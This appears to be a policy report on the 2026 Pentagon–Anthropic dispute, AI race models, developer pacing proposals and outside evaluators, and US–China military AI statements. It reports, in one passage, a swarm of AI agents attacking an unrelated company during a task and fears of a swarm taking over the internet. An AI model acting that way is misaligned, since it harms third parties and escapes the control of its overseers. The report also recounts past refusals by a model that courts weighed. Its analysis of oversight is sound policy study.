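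A little over an hour before the deadline on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies already using it. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The formal letter, dated 3 March, was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On 5 March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

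Negotiations continued even then. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract in an email, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had written the memo that justified calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's main argument was that elected leaders should decide how a country fights because they answer to the public for their wars and company executives do not. The only outside brief supporting the government in its Washington case came from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the institute argued that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the people. It added that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology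 creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

This argument applies even to people who support Anthropic's particular limits. Someone who welcomes a ban on autonomous weapons might object if another supplier refused to let its model help defend an ally. Congress and the courts already decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. If every supplier added its own rules, commanders would also have to follow differing private policies that executives could change at any time.

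Michael also objected that the crew of a ship under attack by a swarm of drones might not have time to call Anthropic for permission. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC in November 2026 that the companies in the Pentagon's supply chain are weapons developers and need software they can use for that work. In that interview he described Anthropic's terms as forbidding weapons development and battlefield management, which is much broader than the two exceptions Amodei had defended.

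Finally, the Pentagon said it could not trust Anthropic because the company had grown hostile to it in the press. A buyer has to trust a product's maker when it can't fully inspect the product. Michael's memo called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases, and Justice Department lawyers argued in July that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

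Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a part in military decisions. Amodei wrote that the company had not objected to any particular operation and that its limits concerned broad kinds of use. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company opposed the use of its product in autonomous weapons because it did not think the product could do that job safely. Its objection to surveillance was more political, because Amodei thought the law had fallen behind.

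The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason for a punishment that affects Anthropic's dealings with other companies. The phrase "all lawful uses" is only as reassuring as the laws behind it, and foreign governments have to consider that Congress, the president and American courts could change what is lawful as soon as next year.

### Two rulings on two laws

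Hegseth had based his measures on two different laws, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Section 3252, on Pentagon purchases for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Whose conduct counts as a risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Early ruling** | March 2026: the judge temporarily blocked the measures | 8 April 2026: the court refused to suspend the designation |
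| **Main ruling** | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| **Position in late 2026** | The ruling against the government remained in effect | The Pentagon could still exclude Claude while Anthropic sought a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. The official justification was a four-page memo that Michael finished after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. By the time of the ruling, government lawyers had backed away from the memo's central claim that Anthropic could change a deployed model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

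The appeals court in Washington gave more weight to the Pentagon's needs from the start. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, in April it compared the financial harm to one company with the danger of judges managing how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". In September the majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude, in the law's sense of the word, by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority thought the law applied to what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

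Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant to cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the majority relied partly on past refusals by Claude that Anthropic had since resolved.

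On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No news of a decision had appeared by December 2026. The Pentagon could therefore still keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors did for it, although the Washington ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

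### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's limits, like Google's, began as a tied-hands signal, because abandoning them would have angered employees and customers who had believed the company. In February 2026, however, the Pentagon attached a penalty to keeping the limits, whereas the penalty usually comes from breaking such a promise. A company that did not care about the two limits would have signed the new terms, so Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it meant what it said.

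Anthropic claims that the dispute lost it billions of dollars in business, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that this is the company's own estimate and that no court has confirmed it. The dispute did not stop investors from buying Anthropic's shares. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price.

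The limits would have been very hard to enforce even if the Pentagon had accepted them. They existed only in the contract, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov to do, or alter the model or shut it down once it was in use. If the Pentagon had used Claude to control an autonomous weapon, the company might never have found out, and a foreign government would have been even less likely to.

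One episode suggests how little Anthropic could see of the military's use of its models. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Freedom Bunker also reports, citing CNBC, that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. Neither case necessarily involved a forbidden use, but a foreign state could take both as reminders of how much military use the two exceptions still allowed.

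### How Chinese observers read the limits

Five researchers at a centre for AI governance at Fudan University, in Shanghai, published the most detailed Chinese interpretation of Anthropic's limits on 17 June 2026. They were mainly responding to Anthropic's call for developers to be able to pause their work together. In their view, Anthropic used its "red lines" on military use to build a reputation for responsibility while it became deeply involved in American national security. They noted that the two limits concerned subjects controversial within the United States, and that they "primarily protect the U.S. domestic public". The limits did not cover foreign military and intelligence work.

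The criticism is largely right about intelligence. The surveillance limit protected Americans, and the Pentagon's terms explicitly allowed analysis of foreign intelligence. The Fudan researchers also cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, to help it use the Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's refusal to help with surveillance of Americans would give a Chinese official little reason to feel safer.

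The limits are less convincing on weapons. Amodei justified the limit on autonomous weapons by the danger to American troops and civilians, and offered to help make the weapons reliable enough to use. People outside the United States are the most likely to face American autonomous weapons, so they could benefit from the limit while it lasts, but they couldn't count on it lasting long.

The argument about reputation could also support the opposite conclusion. If customers and investors reward Anthropic for its limits, the company can recover some of what it loses by keeping them, so the refusal is partly a reducible cost. Anthropic then has a commercial reason to keep its word, which makes the limits more believable but doesn't extend them to the uses that worry China.

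Amodei opened his own statement by saying he wanted to use AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries", so it was hardly addressed to Beijing. He also wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Giving up that revenue was a costly signal, but a Chinese reader would see it as hostile. CSET warns of a similar problem for governments, since American promotion of "democratic AI" can alienate partners who don't share its principles and invite charges of hypocrisy.

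Chinese readers could get a different impression from China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026), which reported the April ruling and noted that another judge had reached a different conclusion. They could learn from the state newspaper that an American company had defied the Pentagon and that American courts disagreed about the consequences. This fits poorly with the belief Xiao found among Chinese military writers, who treated private firms' capabilities as an extension of the state's. The Fudan researchers did not fully share that belief either, since they saw Anthropic as a business with its own motives, though one deeply embedded in the American security system.

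These sources are an academic analysis and a news report, so they do not show how the Chinese government or armed forces interpret the dispute. The Fudan researchers also relied heavily on Western critics and newspapers, and some of their scepticism would be familiar to American readers.

### Can a company reassure a foreign state?

A foreign state can learn something about a company from its refusal, but it mostly wants to know what the company's government will do. If that government can buy a similar model elsewhere, the refusal may only change the supplier. If five developers have a good enough model and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing a particular military use, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the government would probably find a willing seller. The Pentagon's agreements of 1 May, two months after the break with Anthropic, suggest that it had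 little trouble finding companies to accept its general terms.

The developers' decisions are not fully independent. An industry-wide standard, or a shared fear of losing staff, could lead them to refuse together. The designation discouraged refusal, since every other supplier saw what had happened to Anthropic. The company made this point in its request for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling left American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

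Hegseth also threatened to force Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. He did not follow through, and nobody has tested in court whether the act could make a developer remove limits from its model. A foreign planner might take some comfort from Lin's ruling, which showed that an American company could refuse the military and win findings that damaged the military's case. But the planner would also see that in Washington the Pentagon won the power to exclude a supplier over the limits that the supplier sets.

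The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" was also a signal, whether or not anyone intended it. A peaceful government might make the same demand simply because it dislikes taking instructions from suppliers. Suppose 60% of peaceful governments and 80% of aggressive ones would do so. An observer who thought a government was 50% likely to be aggressive should raise that to about 57% after seeing the demand. This small increase makes reassurance harder, and the public argument also drew attention to the issue of autonomous weapons, which might otherwise have stayed within a contract negotiation.

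A refusal would be more reassuring if it covered uses abroad, if outsiders could detect violations, and if a law held every supplier to the same limit. Developers cannot pass such a law, but they can help outsiders understand what their models do. Shoker and colleagues recommend including developers in confidence-building measures, steps that states take to lower the risk of misreading each other. They want states to share the results of tests of a model's abilities, including red teaming, in which testers try to make the model do harm. If a developer had already disclosed the fault that caused a military accident, its government's claim that the accident was a malfunction would be easier to believe.

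Test results can show what a model does without revealing how the developer built it, so companies may be more willing to share them than the model itself. But tests cover only part of what a large model can do, and results for a commercial version may not apply to one that an army has altered. Once a model runs on a classified network, its developer would also need the government's permission to tell a foreign state how it behaves there.

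## Developers' attempts to slow down together

A developer that turns down military work may simply hand it to a competitor. A developer that slows down to make its models safer has a similar problem, because its rivals can use the time to overtake it. Several leading companies have said they would like to slow down together. A joint slowdown would also give foreign governments less reason to hurry, but only if those governments could see it happening and did not think it was meant to protect an American lead.

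### Why rivals cut safety work

Companies in most industries make fairly safe products even though safety costs money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains that buyers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages, and regulators set minimum standards. Like AI developers, drug companies want to reach the market first, but these pressures limit how much safety they can sacrifice to do so.

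All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, and they argued that the same pressures were weaker for AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and even its developer may not understand it well. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it is worth, so it may give too little weight to the largest disasters. Since 2019, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

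Safety work takes time as well as money, and the delay matters more if the first company to finish gets the largest reward. When one company spends less on testing to move faster, its rivals expect to fall behind and have a reason to spend less too. If they all do this, their relative positions stay about the same but their products become more dangerous, in the extreme case so dangerous that even the winner barely benefits.

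Being first isn't always an advantage. A latecomer can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the law is clearer. Askell and colleagues accept that these benefits might outweigh those of an early start, and say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make it easier for companies to keep up their safety work together. These conditions fit the trust dilemma described earlier, with two companies in place of the two countries. With the original scores, each side had to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back before it did the same. The table shows the effect of changing one score at a time.

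| Condition | What it means | Change to the scores | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Companies expect each other to cooperate | None | 2/3 |
| **Shared upside** | All gain a lot if all cooperate | Mutual restraint: 5 instead of 4 | 1/2 |
| **Low exposure** | A company that cooperates alone loses little | Restraint alone: 1 instead of 0 | 1/2 |
| **Low advantage** | A company gains little by exploiting the others' restraint | Racing alone: 2 instead of 3 | 1/2 |
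| **Shared downside** | All lose a lot if nobody cooperates | Mutual racing: 1 instead of 2 | 1/2 |

High trust makes a company more confident that its rival will also hold back, and the other four conditions reduce how confident it needs to be. Small improvements add up. If mutual restraint scores 5 and restraint alone scores 1, a company needs to be only one-third sure that its rival will hold back.

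To create these conditions, Askell and colleagues suggest correcting false beliefs about AI development, working together on research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. For example, a company that wrongly believes the winner will take everything will overestimate what it could gain by racing alone. Companies can agree not to compete by cutting safety work and still try to build better products than each other.

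### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of an AI race in which some kinds of information make a disaster more likely. This matters for oversight because oversight usually brings more information.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

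A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, it gains and loses as follows:

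- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s*, while losing to a rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- It might have won anyway, and would now do so with a less safe system. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

The two balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. If there are two teams and *e* and *μ* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

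If every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead by *Δ* and has a safety level of *s*, the second-place team can win only by lowering its own safety level below *s* − *Δ*. Winning would then be worth less than *s* − *Δ* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team has no reason to try to win if *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so the leader sets *s* at *Δ*/*e*. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

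There is also an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

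The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They then choose their precautions for an average race, whereas a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the largest risks, but a weak team wins only if the others are weak too. The last row is an exception to the rule that more information makes the race more dangerous. If enmity is low and skill matters little, the race is safer when every team knows all the teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own.

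Among other simplifications, the model assumes one race with one winner, while real companies sell one AI model after another and can respond to what their rivals did last year. Nobody can measure *e* or *μ* for actual companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the assumption that contributes most to the model's bad outcomes, a small lead that everyone can see, is close to the truth. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

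### Intentions and capabilities

In the model, reducing enmity always makes the race safer. When enmity (*e*) falls from 1 to 0.5 for two teams with *μ* = 2, the chance of disaster falls from 42% to 23%, even though both teams still have full information. A developer therefore helps if it persuades its rivals that they could live with its success, but it may do harm if it shows them only how close the race is.

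A company can reveal its intentions by letting outsiders read its safety rules, talk to its staff and learn about accidents. It can reveal its capabilities by publishing test scores or the date of its next training run. Revealing intentions often reveals capabilities too, because a report explaining why a dangerous model is under control has to describe what makes it dangerous. The CSET report on costly signals recommends that leaders consider how and through which channels they reveal a capability, as well as whether to "conceal or reveal" it.

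Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with the trust teams need to reach an agreement, so keeping everything secret would not solve the problem. An outsider could instead see both kinds of information and publish mainly what concerns safety, but rivals would then have to trust the outsider.

### Promises that Anthropic made alone

Anthropic had trained a first version of its model Claude by the spring of 2022, but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. The company said it had put safety research first. CSET read the delay as an installment cost. Each month without a product, Anthropic lost customers and publicity that it could not recover by behaving well.

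Anthropic's delay in releasing its model was expensive, but few outsiders knew the model existed, so rivals could not respond to the company's restraint at the time. The delay also did not stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT. More generally, Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that a company can send some signals without changing what it does, but that signals requiring a sacrifice may be "incompatible with competitive success". A developer that sacrifices too much may drop out of the race and stop influencing it.

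Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, promised more explicitly that the company would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. This was an "if-then" commitment, which requires a particular protection if a model gains a particular ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, found that such commitments were often vague and came with little justification, and that companies labelled them as early or exploratory. He defended this approach, arguing that nobody yet understood the risks well enough to write better rules and that mature research could take decades. He expected companies to keep revising their commitments.

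But a company can also use revisions to weaken its promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The new condition removes most of the pledge's value as a signal. In the precipice model, a team with a large lead chooses a high level of safety anyway. It needs a promise when a rival is close behind, which is when Anthropic's pledge no longer applies. Anthropic might not have kept the old pledge in that situation, though. If it had always intended to break the pledge when a less careful rival caught up, the weaker version is at least more honest.

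### From an open letter to a White House accord

The next attempt came in July 2026, when staff at leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). By 28 July the statement had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total later passed 1,300, according to IFP, an American think tank.

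The signatories wanted to be able to arrange a pause later, with support from a third party, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that they "don't want a pause". The letter committed no company to anything, but it let executives know that many of their own staff would welcome a slowdown. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven shows that pressure from staff can work, at least for a while.

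On 12 September Amodei went further and called for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and had been advancing much faster since about the summer. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

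1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about the need for pacing and promised to match Anthropic on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them could make consumers safer but still alarm a foreign defence ministry, which would have to guess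 what the companies had built and whether the Pentagon already had it.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in mid-September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. President Trump also rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

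On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent auditor, and appoint a committee of directors to oversee it all.

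The accord is closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's second step. The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which also quotes Zuckerberg praising the agreement. The signatories set no common limit on the pace of progress. They also did not name a common auditor or a single way of testing models, but they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

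A foreign government has little reason to treat the accord as a credible signal. A company that breaks it may lose some public trust but faces no legal penalty, and a new president or chief executive could ignore the accord. The four layers of control also concern accidents and misuse, and none of them restricts what the American government may do with a model.

### What developers had done by December 2026

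Anthropic carried out most of its first step. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Their access roughly matched that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may object to these in public without revealing the redacted material.

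This arrangement comes close to revealing intentions without revealing capabilities. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withheld the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, and it separated the six METR evaluators from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. It also wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially.

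Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators, which makes their independence harder to prove. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. However, CNA cites a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had become more open.

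Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. How much this matters depends on what the evaluators are looking for. If they had time to read a random fifth of the company's internal documents, they would have a 20% chance of finding a broken promise that left a trace in one document, but an 89% chance if it left traces in ten. Six people could therefore probably tell whether Anthropic routinely ignored its own rules, but might miss a single serious lapse.

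OpenAI's matching commitment was still only a promise in mid-October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wrote that by December developers were giving evaluators some access, but less than an employee has. He attributed this more to the companies' need to protect their intellectual property than to bad faith.

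On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had also begun to slow its own work. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no security incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also put new frontier releases on hold until it could better detect misuse. It barred any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on its successors for 14 days, except on safety research.

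Anthropic gives up more by delaying than by making a statement. If it leads the next company by three months, a six-week delay uses up half of that lead. Outsiders can't easily check the reason for the delay, though, because a company short of chips or facing a technical problem could also describe its delay as caution. METR's staff are better placed to find out, and could also check the 14-day rule.

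Competitors did not visibly follow. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had expressed support for Amodei's September proposal, according to Alberto. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. The releases leave Anthropic close to the worst outcome of the trust dilemma, in which one side holds back alone, though they don't prove that Google neglected safety.

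Amodei believes that competition for staff spreads responsible practices among AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls telling new recruits to explain to the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He claims that after a few such messages, other companies took much more interest in the practice. If he is right, better recruiting makes up for some of what a company loses through restraint. thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead its competitors about what matters to recruits.

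### Competition law

An agreement between rivals to slow down could be illegal. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, prohibits companies from colluding at their customers' expense, for example by fixing prices. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem for companies, since they would all earn more if they agreed to end it. But customers benefit from the low prices, so the law forbids such an agreement. Cutting safety work is more like pollution, because people outside the market bear much of the harm and would benefit from an agreement to stop.

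If AI developers agreed to delay better models for the sake of safety, a court might not accept that reason as a defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable.

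The legal risk depends on what developers agree to do. Joint safety research and common testing methods leave each company free to decide what to build and when to sell it. A shared limit on training or an agreed release date would restrict competition much more directly. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The White House accord does not change any law, so this obstacle remains.

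Legislation could slow developers down together without an agreement between them, because they would all have to obey the same legal limit. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a possible law. It would require risk assessments, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance. A new model could not help build its successor for 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). That is four to six times as long as Anthropic's own waiting period. A law would also stay in force when a company changed its chief executive, though a later Congress could repeal it.

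### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, accused Amodei of letting the leading companies write the rules and "close the club behind them". He argued that the rules would have this effect because they were aimed only at frontier developers, which can afford many lawyers. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complained that Amodei had not explained how to restrain the officials who could shut down AI systems. Others suspected that Amodei's September essay was marketing for Anthropic's coming share sale.

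Whatever its motives, a company in the lead gains if everyone slows down. Anthropic and xAI were both raising or planning to raise large sums while they backed a slower pace of AI development, a tension that Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes. Competitors therefore can't infer much from Anthropic's support for rules that would apply to everyone.

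Some details of the proposal fit the accusation poorly. A small start-up would not face the rules until it built a model near the frontier. thezvi quotes Amodei as arguing that compliance should not shield companies from lawsuits, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws. A company that only wanted protection would probably have asked for the opposite. Anthropic also announced the delay to its next model 11 days after its shares began trading, so the delay is hard to explain as a sales pitch for them.

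Other critics want stricter limits on AI than Amodei does. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei replies that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

### Beijing's answer

Chinese commentators saw the September proposal as a way to hold China back. The *Global Times*, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, called it an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and exclude China from the governance of AI. Alberto, who quotes the article, also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to President Xi Jinping, but that attribution is second-hand. Chinese diplomats may also be less harsh in private than the newspaper is in public.

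The accusation has some basis in what Amodei wrote. He hoped that pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing America's lead. He also supported limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A Chinese official could conclude that agreeing to the plan would mean accepting second place. The Fudan researchers had shown similar suspicion in June, in their response to Anthropic's earlier call for developers to be able to pause together.

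Anthropic's six-week delay nevertheless gave Chinese developers time to catch up. Amodei put the leading American developers' advantage over Chinese ones at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that, so a Chinese company that kept working could close a noticeable part of the gap with Anthropic. The delay is a real concession if Beijing believes it, but the people best able to confirm it work for an American nonprofit that Anthropic chose.

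Governments could make a more persuasive offer than one company can. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to draw up guidelines for managing rapid progress and prepare ways to verify them. Until that happens, Chinese planners have to weigh a company's chief executive's wish to slow down against the position of the US president, who commands the armed forces and says that whoever wins AI wins.

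## American and Chinese statements on military AI

Between 2023 and 2026 the American and Chinese governments made statements about military AI, some separately and some together. A government can promise more than a company can, because it commands the armed forces. But none of these statements was legally binding, and neither government gave the other a way to check that it was keeping its commitments.

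### The Hague, Geneva and Lima

The US State Department launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. States that endorse it agree, among other things, to test military AI thoroughly, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, and to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

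States that endorse the declaration do not have to show anyone their test results, and they face no penalty for ignoring it. When the State Department revised the declaration in November 2023, it also removed the boldest sentence, which called for human control over every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington may only have wanted more signatures, since its own policy already required a person "in the loop" for such decisions, but a suspicious reader could still conclude that it wanted more freedom.

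Also in November 2023, the United States and China recognised a need for formal talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first official dialogue on the subject, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Neither side took on any obligation. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans called the discussions "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

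The delegations were an odd match. Washington sent technology specialists from the National Security Council and the State Department, while Beijing sent the foreign ministry department that handles North America. The channel did not survive the change of American government in 2025, and neither did the State Department post, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. The two countries then went more than two years without official talks on AI, as Xiao Qian (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out. (Xiao Qian works at Tsinghua University in Beijing and did not write the dissertation on AlphaGo.)

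President Biden and President Xi got further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) reports that China had never said this before. The United States gave up almost nothing by making the statement, because it repeated existing policy, but it was a small concession for China, which had long resisted talks about its nuclear weapons.

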